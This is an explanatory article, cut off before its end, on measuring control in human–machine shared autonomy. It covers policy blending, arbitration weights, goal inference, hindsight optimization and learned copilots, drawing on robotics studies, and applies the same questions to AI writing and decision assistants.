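# Measuring who is in control when a person and an AI assistant act together

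## How a person and a machine come to share one control

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same system at the same time. For instance, a driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the steering wheel, or a wheelchair user steers toward a doorway while the chair corrects the path. Engineers build such systems because neither party does the whole job well alone. The machine may move more precisely, but it often lacks direct information about what the person is trying to do. The person has that information but may have a poor instrument for acting on it. For example, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a feeding experiment in which users controlled a whole robot arm with a two-axis joystick and had to switch between three modes to reach all of its movements.

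When a person and a machine together guide a fork to the right bite of food, the result alone does not show how much each contributed. The designer has to decide beforehand how much control to allow each of them. Determining afterwards who produced the result is a separate question and needs its own measures.

In 1963, the engineer Raymond Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's input was imprecise. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, count this design among the first cases of a robot that assists its remote operator. Rosenberg (1993) later introduced virtual fixtures, computer-generated guides that are overlaid on the operator's sense of a remote workspace and steady the hand as a ruler steadies a pencil.

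Many researchers use the term "shared autonomy" when the machine must also infer the person's goal. But *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026), a review of 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, treats "shared autonomy" and "shared control" as interchangeable. The narrower sense of shared autonomy is worth keeping, because much of the difficulty in saying who determined a result comes from the machine's guess about the goal.

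### One arm and two cups

A person uses a joystick to move a robot arm toward one of two cups on a table. The robot can grasp either cup but must guess which one the person wants. Dragan and Srinivasa used nearly the same arrangement with eight people, who moved the arm by moving their own bodies in front of a tracking system. Two objects were always within reach, and the experimenters made the farther one the goal so that a robot that guessed the nearer object could start out wrong.

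Why not let the person name the cup? With two cups that would do. But Javdani and colleagues point out that goals often form a continuum, such as the size of a bite or the exact spot at which to set something down, and that earlier work found explicit instructions a hindrance to smooth collaboration. So the machine reads the goal from the movement, in a loop:

1. The person looks at the arm and the cups, which together make up the state, and pushes the stick. That push is the human command, u.
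2. The machine registers the state and u, and updates its estimate of the goal, g. This step is goal inference. A crude version picks the cup closest to the hand. A better one compares the route so far with the shortest route to each cup, and marks down the cup for which that route would be a long detour.
3. From the estimate the machine computes a command of its own, a. It need not have settled on one cup to do so: while the hand is still far back, a forward motion brings it nearer to both.
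4. A rule turns u and a into the one command that the arm executes. Roboticists call this arbitration, and a widely used rule is a weighted average of the two commands.
5. The arm moves, the state changes, and both parties react to the new state, which starts the loop again.

In the notation of Javdani and colleagues, the next state depends on the present state, the person's input u and the machine's action a. The two parties' shares of control can't simply be read off from u and a, because a itself depends on u: the machine guesses which cup the person wants from the person's pushes. If the person nudges the stick to the left for half a second and then lets it rest, the machine may infer the left cup and carry the hand the remaining forty centimetres. The machine then accounts for nearly all of the distance travelled, but a nudge to the right would have sent the hand to the other cup. Anyone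 measuring influence therefore has to specify whether they mean influence over which cup the hand reached or over the path it took.

### Sharing, trading and supervising

The usual distinction between shared and traded control goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In shared control the human and the computer are active at the same time, whereas in traded control they take turns. With the cups, trading might mean that the person drives the arm to within a hand's breadth of the left cup and presses a button, after which the robot completes the grasp and the stick has no effect. The machine can also trigger the switch itself, for instance when its confidence in one cup passes a threshold.

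The best-known example of traded control is in aviation, where the pilot serves as backup to the autopilot. Traded control is weakest at the handover. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) list loss of skill, loss of situation awareness and overreliance among the persistent problems that researchers identified decades ago. They expect shared control to ease many of these because the person stays in the loop, but they concede that solid evidence is missing, partly because most trials have compared shared control with manual control rather than with traded control.

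In supervisory control, which Ferrell and Sheridan described in 1967, the person sets intermediate goals and monitors, while the machine achieves each goal on its own. For example, the person taps the left cup on a screen and watches a robot arm fetch it. The person gives only a few general commands, and the machine runs the control loop alone between them.

These categories overlap. Sharing does not have to mean mixing two commands for the same movement, since the person can place the gripper while the robot sets its angle. Hagenow and colleagues recount that early writers classed both shared and traded control as types of supervisory control. The distinction specifies when each party gives input and how general its commands are, and both matter for measurement. An observer can say who was moving the arm at a given second under pure trading, but that question often has no answer under sharing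 because, as Abbink and colleagues note, the joint plan or action can differ from what either party would have produced alone.

A second way to describe such systems is by level of automation. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts by itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the development of such scales from there, through later refinements, to SAE J3016, the driving automation scale that regulators and carmakers rely on. ARC adopts the five levels for AI agents from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are named for the user's remaining role.

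| Level | User's role | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action, and the agent acts on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out the work; the user can change the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval |
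| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off switch |

A level of autonomy describes the opportunities to act that a design gives the user, not what the user does with them. Somebody who approves forty requests without reading them is at the same level as somebody who studies each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals as an open problem at the approver level.

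### Authority, influence and the feeling of control

"Control" has been doing several jobs at once, and they need separate names.

Control authority is how much a party's input can change what the system does, or how much the design permits it to. The design fixes this before anyone acts. If a firm push on the stick always stops the robot, the person has the authority to override it even when they don't push. Some systems can vary the division of authority while they run, but the design still determines who may vary it. In adaptive automation the machine does, and in adaptable automation the person does. The first guideline Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) give in *Haptic shared control* is that the human operator should always remain in control, and they report wide agreement that the human should keep final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan dispute that as a general rule. They argue that whether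 the human should have final authority depends on the context, because people have limited capabilities and authority comes with responsibility. For example, final authority is of little use to a driver who has a fifth of a second to brake.

Exercised influence is how much a party's input actually changed what happened in a given run or set of runs. The design limits this influence but does not determine it.

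Felt control is how much a person believes or senses that they caused the result. Psychologists call it the sense of agency. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "the experience of volition and control over one's actions and outcomes".

Authority, exercised influence and the feeling of control can differ, as an imagined case shows. Suppose a firm push on the stick gives the person sole command of the arm at once, but the software otherwise ignores the stick and always picks the left cup, because the coffee is usually there. Every morning the person rests a hand on the stick, wants coffee, and sees the arm go left. They have complete authority but exercise no influence over the choice of cup, because the arm would have gone left without their hand on the stick. They may well feel in charge,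 since the arm went where they wanted and they could have stopped it.

A veto matters even when nobody uses it, because the person would have stopped the arm on its way to the wrong cup. This is why the definition covers a set of runs as well as a single one. If the set includes mornings when the person wants tea from the right-hand cup and pushes the joystick, their influence appears in the record. But a record with no overrides fits both a person who wanted coffee every day and one who sometimes wanted tea, saw the arm set off to the left, and let it go. The log of commands is identical for both. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know the goal from some source other than the joystick, as Dragan and Srinivasa did by assigning the object in advance.

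Assistance can also reduce a person's feeling of control. *Independence in the Home* (2023) describes a person with quadriplegia who operates a mobile robot through a wearable interface. It cites earlier studies in which giving the robot more autonomy reduced the user's feeling of control. The system's designers therefore limited the robot's share of control to particular joints. Engineers try to preserve the feeling for its own sake, but as the coffee drinker shows, having it is weak evidence that the person's input made a difference.

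### From the cup to the page

A slower version of the same loop describes a person writing a document with a language assistant. The state is the draft. The human command u is a request, an edit or a click that accepts a suggestion. The machine command a is the text that the assistant proposes or writes into the file, and g is what the person is trying to say, which the assistant has to infer from a few lines of instruction. The interface implements the arbitration rule. A tool that displays suggestions and waits lets the person veto each one, whereas an agent that edits the file directly leaves the person to undo unwanted changes afterward.

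A person and an AI assistant who write together mostly take turns, so they are closer to trading control than to sharing it, in Sheridan and Verplank's terms. But their contributions are still hard to separate. If the assistant drafts a sentence, the person trims it and the assistant then smooths it, the sentence belongs to both. The person's opening request may also have determined the argument of the whole page.

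The assistant can also help with a decision rather than a document. Suppose a person is unsure whether to take a job in another city, talks it over with the assistant for half an hour, and accepts the offer. The person alone carries out the final act, with no command from the machine. Abbink and colleagues exclude decision support systems from their 2018 definition of shared control for this reason. Such systems serve only the perception side of the cycle from perception to action, and do not close it by themselves. The exclusion seems right about authority, since the person could have refused the offer, but it does not settle the question of influence, because the assistant's account of the two cities may have decided the matter.

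Robotics research has rarely studied such cases directly. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, four used language as the human input and three used large language models, most commonly to specify a task or infer intent. In that work, people use language to command a robot's physical movements.

Javdani and colleagues assume that the user's goal stays fixed and that the assistance changes neither the goal nor the user's actions. This is close enough to the truth for someone reaching for coffee. But someone who asks for advice about a decision may have no settled goal yet, and the conversation can supply one. The machine then cannot treat the goal g as a fixed target to infer, because the exchange changes it.

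What methods does robotics have for measuring who is in control when a person and a machine act on the same thing? Do those methods still work when that thing is what the person believes?

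## Mixing two commands by a weight

The simplest way to turn two commands into one is to average them. If u is the person's command and a the machine's, the arm executes

(1−α)u + αa

where the arbitration weight α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the person drives the arm alone, and at α = 1 the machine does. Dragan and Srinivasa introduced this rule in 2012 as policy blending (in robotics, a policy is a rule that assigns a command to each situation). They let α change from moment to moment, so that the machine can stay in the background while the hand is far from both cups and do most of the steering near the end. If the machine has guessed the right cup, the average also forgives clumsy input, because the machine's command pulls a stray push back on course.

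Of the 195 recent papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 32 blended the two inputs, and only optimization was more common, with 41. Part of the appeal is that many older methods turn out to be the same formula with different choices of a and α:

| Earlier method | Machine command a | Weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Potential field that keeps a robot off obstacles | A push away from the obstacles | Constant |
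| Virtual fixture along a path | The person's own command, projected onto the path | The stiffness of the fixture |
| Robot that completes a grasp | The full motion to the object | 0 until the hand is close, then 1 |
| Robot that holds a cylinder straight while the person inserts it in a socket | The correct orientation | 1 for orientation; the person keeps the rest |

The formula also covers traded control because, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out, switching is blending with a weight that gives all control to one party or the other. Because the formula is so general, it determines little by itself about how a system behaves, which depends on how the machine arrives at a and α.

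### Guessing the goal from the movement

The crude method from the two-cup example, picking the nearest goal, ignores how the hand got there. Dragan and Srinivasa call it amnesic prediction.

Their alternative uses the whole path. For each goal g they assume a cost C_g, such as the length of the path, and they assume that a person heading for g takes a given path with a probability proportional to exp(−C_g), so that wasteful paths become exponentially rare. Bayes' rule then converts the probability of the path given the goal into the probability of the goal given the path. The exact calculation sums over every path the hand could take, which is too expensive for an arm with many joints. They therefore approximate each sum by the cheapest path and the curvature of the cost around it. If the cost is quadratic, the curvature is constant and drops out, and the machine chooses the goal with the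 highest value of

P(g) · exp(−C_g(s→h) − C\*_g(h→g)) / exp(−C\*_g(s→g))

Here s is where the hand started and h is where it is now. C_g(s→h) is the cost of the path so far, C\*_g(h→g) is the lowest cost of getting from h to the goal, and C\*_g(s→g) is the lowest cost of getting there from the start. P(g) is the probability of the goal before anyone moved. Apart from P(g), each goal's score depends only on its detour, the extra cost of the actual route over the best one.

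Suppose the hand has moved 30 cm straight ahead. One cup is now 20 cm to its right and the other is 50 cm further ahead. Amnesic prediction picks the near cup. Now take path length as the cost function, in units of 10 cm. The direct route from the start to the near cup is 3.6 units, but the route through the hand's current position is 5, a detour of 1.4. The far cup involves no detour. If both cups were equally likely beforehand, the far cup now has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.4), or about 80%. With lengths in centimetres, the same detour would make the far cup practically certain, so the choice of unit is in effect an assumption about how directly people steer.

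Dragan and Srinivasa ran both methods on their participants' recorded movements. The path-based method predicted the correct object for much more of the movement. The comparison disadvantaged amnesic prediction because the target was always the farther object. They estimated that this lowered its score by almost 0.5 on a success scale from 0 to 1, but the path-based method still scored higher with that difference added back.

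When the machine infers the goal from path length, two goals that lie on one line from the start score equally until the hand reaches the first, and any small wobble shifts the guess toward the farther one. People also don't steer by path length alone. Some participants moved the arm one joint at a time, which makes the path longer than necessary and can make the machine guess the wrong goal.

### From confidence to weight

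Once the machine has a goal, it plans a route there and takes the next step of that route as a. The weight remains. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on how much confidence the machine has in its guess. In their experiment they computed confidence as

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the guessed goal and D a distance beyond which confidence is zero. With D at 50 cm and the cup 20 cm away, c is 0.6. Another option is to use the probability of the goal from the formula above.

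The designer then chooses how α rises with c. Under timid assistance, α grows with confidence but levels off below 1, so the person's command always keeps some weight. Under aggressive assistance, the machine takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold. The difference matters most when the guess is wrong. With the distance measure, confidence can be high for a wrong cup just because the hand passes close to it.

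Eight students took part in Dragan and Srinivasa's study. Each used both modes on four kinds of task, which combined an easy or hard object to reach with a right or wrong guess by the robot. In the hard tasks, the object was at the limit of what the body-tracking interface could reach. For right guesses, the experimenters told the robot which object the person wanted. For wrong guesses, the robot moved toward the nearest object and changed course only when the person's input came closer to the correct one.

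A task took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and tasks with a wrong guess took 30.1 seconds longer than those with a right one. The aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower overall than the timid mode, but this average comes from a robot that guessed wrong half the time. When the guess was right, aggressive help was faster for every participant on hard tasks and took about the same time as timid help on easy ones. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than about 16% of the time. This threshold is based on eight people using one robot, whose errors they could still correct. The tolerable error rate would presumably be lower if a wrong movement knocked over a glass.

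The results also help explain why earlier studies disagreed. One found that users preferred to click on a goal and leave the rest to the robot, while another found that they preferred manual control. The first used a hard motion-planning problem, where autonomy saved a lot of time. The second used grasping tasks that took about as long in either mode.

Preferences mostly followed speed, with a correlation of 0.66, but on easy tasks where the robot guessed correctly, some participants chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa's short account of the same study, adds that users who had seen the robot go wrong stopped trusting the aggressive mode and could not tell from its motion whether it was right. The longer journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa,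 2013), concludes that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user.

In the aggressive mode, a few participants followed the robot's motion with their own bodies without realising that they were not in control, and they found that its motion matched their intentions very well. They felt a high degree of control even though the weight on their command was zero.

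The participants still had some influence, because a and α both depended on what they did. When the robot headed for the wrong object, people quickly moved against it. That lowered its confidence, and the robot began to follow them again. A participant who was content with the robot's motion could have done the same at any time.

### Why α is not a share of the outcome

The weight α does not measure the machine's share of control, as a short calculation shows. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) treats it as that share when it fixes the weight at 0.5 by rule of thumb and describes the robot and the operator as contributing equally to the final velocity.

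Let the arm move along a line, with position x, and let the commands be velocities. The machine has guessed the cup at x = 0, but the person wants the one at x = 1 and pushes steadily toward it with u = 1. The machine pulls back in proportion to the distance from its own cup, so a = −Kx, where K is how strongly it reacts. The arm's velocity is then

(1−α) − αKx

and the arm comes to rest where this is zero, at x = (1−α)/(αK).

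With α = 0.25, the resting point is 3/K. If K = 1, the arm comes to rest at x = 3, well past the person's cup at x = 1, and the person needs only a third of a full push to hold it at the cup. If K = 10, the arm stops at x = 0.3, short of the cup. The machine has a quarter of the weight in both cases, but it keeps the person from the cup only when it reacts strongly enough. With K = 1, it would need a weight of about 0.77 to stop the arm at x = 0.3.

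The machine can do this because the size of its command has no limit. At x = 0.3 with K = 10, a is −3, three times the size of the person's push. If the designer limits both commands to the range from −1 to 1, the machine can contribute at most 0.25 against the person's 0.75, and the arm keeps moving toward the person's cup. So α does indicate who would win a direct conflict, provided both commands have the same range.

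The weight α does not measure how much the person and the machine each determine the motion when their commands agree. Suppose the machine copies the person, so that a = u. The executed command is then u whatever the weight, and the person determines the whole motion even at α = 0.9.

Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with two exceptions, blending never produces an inescapable local minimum, a state in which the arm stays put no matter what the person commands. In one exception, the machine responds to every possible command u with an exactly opposite command, a = −ku, and its weight α is exactly 1/(k+1), so the two always cancel. In the other, the machine has full weight and commands no motion. The arm is stuck for good only if the blended command, (1−α)u + αa, is zero for every u. If α is 0 for even one nonzero u, the arm executes that command and moves. If there is no such u, the machine's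 command must cancel every command from the person exactly.

The theorem guarantees that some input will move the arm, but not that any input will move it where the person wants. Suppose the joystick allows pushes between −1 and 1, and the machine has α = 0.25 and K = 10 with no limit on its command. At x = 0.3, a full push to the right holds the arm still, and easing off makes it drift back left. The state is therefore escapable, and the theorem holds. But an arm that starts at the machine's cup can never go beyond 0.3 in either direction, so it cannot reach the person's cup.

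### Two safe commands and a collision

Averaging can also turn two safe commands into an unsafe one, however strongly the machine reacts. Suppose a robot is driving toward a pole. The person steers to pass it half a metre to the left, and the machine plans to pass it half a metre to the right. With equal weights, the robot drives into the pole. If the robot needs 35 cm between its centre and the pole's, every weight between 0.15 and 0.85 leads to a collision, so the robot passes safely only when one party decides almost alone.

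*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes this dilemma in general terms. Near-equal weights are unsafe, a heavy machine weight overrides a good choice by the person, and a heavy human weight leaves the person without help. The paper also shows when averaging is right. If the machine's forecast of good routes is a bell curve with a single peak, and the penalty for departing from the person's command has the same shape, then the best compromise is exactly a weighted average, and the machine's weight rises as its forecast narrows. This gives α a clear meaning, but only when there is one good way to go. When either party's forecast has several peaks, as it does in front of a pole, the average of the two favourite routes is generally not the best compromise, however one measures agreement between person and machine. The argument is mathematical, and the paper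 reports no experiments.

In a real control loop, the machine may change its plan as the robot drifts to the person's side, so a crash is not certain. But Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, warns that it can be very hard to predict when a blend will fail badly. Adding a guard that ignores any human command that looks unsafe can block good commands too. In his example, a robot is in a corridor where a crowd is waiting for the lift. The operator hears that the lift is coming, knows the way ahead is about to clear, and steers straight on. The guard detects only people in the way, so it discards the command and sends the robot to the wall. Trautman instead proposes considering several routes for both parties and picking the combination that is jointly most probable. In front of the pole, that would usually be the machine's second-best route, on the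 person's side.

A different remedy leaves such choices to the person. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, have the robot compute a direction for each possible goal and check whether the directions agree. The directions disagree when the hand is between two objects or in front of an obstacle, and training then rewards the system for staying close to the person's command. When they agree, training rewards it for staying close to the robot's command. The resulting controller did better than direct control in tests with simulated users.

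Some commands can't be averaged. If a person in a simulated grid presses "up" and the machine chooses "right", no command lies between them. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* avoids this problem by making both parties' commands random, so that the blend is a set of probabilities for "up" and "right".

*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (Maeda, 2022) shows how poorly a fixed weight carries over from one scene to the next. A simulated operator had to steer a robot around an obstacle on its learned path. The highest α at which the operator could still avoid a collision was 0.1 in one layout and 0.6 after Maeda moved the obstacle. Maeda's own method has no explicit weight. The robot treats the person's input as a disturbance and gradually returns from wherever the person has pushed it to a course that ends at the goal.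 This avoided collisions in both layouts. With 11 human participants, it performed about as well as ordinary teleoperation and required much less intervention, often over 60% less.

### Separate weights, and giving control back

A robot hand has to be in the right place and at the right angle. A single α for both usually depends on position alone and approaches 1 as the hand nears the object. The machine then takes over the angle as well, even though the person may not have started to turn the hand and may want to grasp the object from the side instead of from above.

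Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, give each of the six dimensions of movement its own weight. For each dimension, they calculate how much help the robot would give based on its position and how much the person would expect based on the position of their own hand. The weight falls between these two amounts, at a point that depends on an estimate of how willing the person is to accept help. They infer that willingness from changes in the person's speed, using a model from psychology and several manually set constants.

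Ten volunteers used the method to move kitchen utensils from a holder to a bin, with 90 runs for each way of setting the weights. Trials were faster with the separate weights. The success rate was also higher, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.092). The clearest gain was that the executed motion more often pointed in roughly the same direction as the person's command. The method was designed to do nearly that, so the difference in speed is more informative.

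A harder problem arises when the person wants something that is not on the robot's list of goals. Suppose the list has only two cups and the person reaches for a spoon. The movement fits neither cup, with a likelihood of, say, 0.001 under one and 0.00001 under the other. But the probabilities of the listed goals have to add up to 1, so the first cup gets a probability of 99%, and a robot that bases α on that figure will pull hard toward the wrong object.

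Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, ask instead how well the best goal explains the movement in absolute terms. Their measure, β, is the scale of the cost that the two-cup calculation had to assume. They estimate it for each goal from the person's own movement:

β = tk / (2 × detour)

where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in the command, and the detour is the extra cost defined earlier. A direct path gives a high β. Zurek and colleagues write α for the person's weight. In the notation used here, the machine's weight is 1 − 1/β when β is above 1 and zero otherwise. After ten steps in three dimensions, a detour of 5 gives β = 3 and a machine weight of two thirds, and with a detour of 15 or more the person has full control. When the best available goal explains the movement this badly, the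 robot can ask for demonstrations and add the new task to its list.

A study in which 11 people steered a simulated arm from the keyboard compared this method with no assistance and with blending based on distance. When the robot knew the goal, both kinds of help did about equally well. When it did not, distance-based blending pulled people toward the wrong goal and they had to resist it, whereas the new method left them about as well off as with no help. After five demonstrations of the missing task, the new method reduced their effort. The method inherently has trouble telling a very unsteady person heading for a known goal from a steady person heading for an unknown one, which matters for assistive robots because their users may have the least steady input.

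### Steering a pretrained robot model

In the systems so far, engineers gave the machine a list of goals and a planner. A vision-language-action model needs neither. It is a large neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and puts out robot movements. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blend a person's gamepad commands with the output of such a model, π0.5, without retraining it or estimating the person's goal. The blend covers the six numbers for moving and turning the hand, and the gripper follows a separate rule that gives priority to the person. When the gamepad is idle, the model has full control. When the person pushes, one of three rules sets α:

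- Takeover sets α to 0, so the model's movement command has no effect until the person lets go.
- Blending sets α to 0.5.
- Cosine sets α to 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. The model gets almost all of the weight when they point the same way, half when they are at right angles and almost none when they are opposed.

Fourteen people tried all three rules and plain teleoperation in simulation, and thirteen of them also used a real arm. The tasks included putting cups on plates and taking a pen out of a cup.

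| Control | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Time with human input, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Cosine | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% |

On the real arm, each way of combining person and model did far better than either alone, and people steered for less than half the time. Takeover did best there, and it never mixes the two movement commands. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms it is traded control, triggered by touching the stick. The 50/50 average did no better than plain teleoperation in simulation, where one task required a long movement directly opposite to the model's. With equal weights, equal and opposite commands cancel and the hand stops. The statistical tests compared each rule only with teleoperation, so the order among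 the three rules is less certain than the advantage over manual control.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the system at home with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience controlling robot arms. On the real arm, he succeeded as often with assistance as without it and finished 15.5% faster. But he found all three rules more work than plain teleoperation on that arm, and he ranked teleoperation first both there and in simulation. He had not trained with the new rules and did not know which one was active, so practice might have changed his mind. Zhou and colleagues note that his preference fits earlier findings that some users would rather keep control than get the best performance.

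Blending and Cosine also leave the problem of the pole unsolved. Zhou and colleagues concede that both may steer the arm into an obstacle when the model wants to pass it on the left and the person on the right. With Cosine, the outcome depends on the angle between the two commands. If they are at right angles, each gets half the weight and the hand moves in a direction between them. If they differ by only 40 degrees, the model gets 99% of the weight, and the person's choice of side has little effect.

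## Assistance that plans around the person's input

A weighted average combines the person's and the machine's finished commands. The machine can instead take the person's command as input and compute what to add to it or execute in its place. Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, call this policy shaping, in which the two inputs act in series rather than in parallel as they do in blending. Most such systems have no α, so an observer must measure the person's authority by examining how the system responds to different commands.

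### Helping before the goal is clear

Most blending systems predict the person's goal before they start helping, so they wait when the person seems equally likely to want either of two cups. Javdani and colleagues noticed that waiting is often unnecessary, because some movements help whichever cup the person wants.

They treat the goal as a hidden part of the state. For each possible goal g, the machine can work out V_g(x), the lowest cost of finishing the task from state x if g is the goal. An ideal assistant would minimise the expected cost over all the goals, allowing for everything that it will learn from the person later on. With continuous positions and movements, that problem is too hard to solve exactly. Javdani and colleagues therefore use a shortcut called hindsight optimization, which estimates the remaining cost as

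V(x) ≈ Σ P(g) · V_g(x)

where the sum runs over the goals and P(g) is the current probability of each. The machine then picks the action a that lowers this estimate most. In effect, it assumes that it will know the goal one step from now. This is optimistic, so the true expected cost is never below the estimate. It also means that the machine never moves just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues accept this because the person keeps giving input anyway, and because earlier work suggests that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

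Suppose both cups are 40 cm ahead of the hand, one of them 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, so that each is 50 cm away. If the cost is the distance left to travel, the estimate falls fastest in the direction

a = P(left) · (−0.6, 0.8) + P(right) · (0.6, 0.8)

where the first number in each pair is sideways speed, the second is forward speed, and 1 is full speed. With equal probabilities, a is (0, 0.8), and the robot moves straight ahead at 80% of full speed. If the left cup becomes 80% likely, a is (−0.36, 0.8), and the robot starts to drift left. Once the hand is level with the cups and midway between them, no movement helps with both. The robot then stays still if the cups are equally likely, and moves left at 0.6 if the left one is 80% likely. Under Dragan and Srinivasa's distance-based confidence, with a cutoff of 50 cm, a blending system would give no help at all at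 the start.

The arm executes the sum u + a, so nothing scales the person's command down. In this example a never exceeds full speed, because it is an average of two arrows of length 1. If a full push on the stick also commands full speed, the person can always stop the arm.

The machine also has to avoid treating its own movements as evidence of the person's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's method predicts the goal from the path the hand has taken. If the robot moved the hand toward the left cup, the method would rate that cup as more likely, and the robot would then help more in that direction. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by updating the probabilities from the person's commands alone.

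### Faster, with less feeling of control

Javdani and colleagues compared the hindsight method with blending in a grasping study. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass, once with each method. They were faster with the hindsight method (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they felt less in control. One participant who had become faster with the hindsight method still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants averaged 2.9 on a preference scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the hindsight method), though with ten people this could be chance.

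Some of the participants who liked the method let the robot do most of the task and pushed only to correct it. One never pushed along the axis on which the robot was approaching all three objects anyway. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, perhaps because it approached the objects in a way they would not have chosen.

A second study used the harder feeding task. The researchers recruited 23 people without disabilities and analysed results from 22. Participants used the two-axis joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. They did this five times with each of four methods: direct control, blending, the hindsight method and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite.

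The difficult part, turning the fork to point downward, came at the start, when any of the three bites could still be the goal. The blending system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level it needed to help, and it helped only 31% of the time. It required less joystick movement than direct control but was no better in success, speed or the number of mode switches. The hindsight method began turning the fork immediately. It did better than both blending and direct control on all four measures, and eight of the 22 participants never had to switch modes with it.

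Full autonomy was faster still, but people disliked having no choice of food. One complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Participants felt less in control with each increase in assistance, from direct control to blending, the hindsight method and full autonomy. They still ranked the hindsight method above blending, so on a hard task they accepted feeling less in control in return for help when they needed it. The hindsight method also limited their authority when the robot misjudged the position of a bite, because it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it.

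Javdani and colleagues also tracked the size of the robot's command relative to the person's. The ratio started high and fell, because many people waited until the fork was near all three bites before steering to the one they wanted. Measured by effort, the robot did most of the early work. But it would have started much the same way for any of the bites, and the person's later steering decided which one the fork reached.

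### A copilot with a tolerance

Hindsight planning needs a list of goals, a model of how the arm moves and a model of how people steer toward a goal. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes an assistant, called a copilot, that uses none of these and instead learns by trial and error from rewards. A neural network takes in the state and the person's command and estimates Q, the total future reward from each possible action. Some of the reward follows fixed rules, such as a penalty for speed and tilt, and the rest depends on whether the attempt succeeds.

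The copilot discards every action that is much worse than the best one, and executes whichever remaining action is most similar to the person's command. An action passes if

Q − Q_min ≥ (1 − τ) · (Q_best − Q_min)

where Q_min is the value of the worst action, Q_best is the value of the best, and τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Reddy and colleagues call the tolerance α, but it runs in the opposite direction to the arbitration weight. At τ = 0 the copilot executes only the best action, and at τ = 1 it executes whatever the person commands.

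Suppose the worst action is worth 0, the best is worth 10 and the person's chosen action is worth 5. With τ = 0.6, the threshold is 4, so the person's command goes through unchanged. With τ = 0.3, the threshold is 7, so the copilot substitutes the most similar action worth at least 7.

The person's command also tells the copilot where the person wants to go. Reddy and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft at a marked site, with the site hidden from the copilot. One of their simulated pilots fired only the side thruster that pushed toward the site and ignored gravity. The best tolerance for this pilot was 0, which meant that the copilot executed whatever action it rated best and used the pilot's commands only as clues to the site's location. The pilot could not insist on a command, but it could still influence where the craft landed.

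A command's influence also depends on the copilot's training. The same simulated pilot landed successfully in 46% of attempts with a copilot that had trained with it, but in none with a copilot that had trained with a different pilot that was slow to change its actions.

Twelve people then played a version of the game with sturdier landing legs, at a tolerance of 0.6. Whenever they pressed no key, the tolerance dropped to 0 and the copilot flew by itself. All twelve landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. They also landed more often than the copilot did alone, but crashed more often too. Participants found the help somewhat inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much.

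In a smaller test, four people flew a real quadrotor and had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at an object known only to the pilot. When the copilot assisted them, they first turned the camera toward the object and then let the copilot fly to the pad.

### Adding noise to the person's command

Learning from rewards requires someone to write a reward function. It also takes so many attempts that training usually relies on a simulated user, and real users may behave differently. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, instead trained a copilot on recordings of expert behaviour. They used a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. The network learns to remove noise that has been added to recorded actions. Given pure noise, it produces an action typical of the recordings, which may lead to any of the recorded goals.

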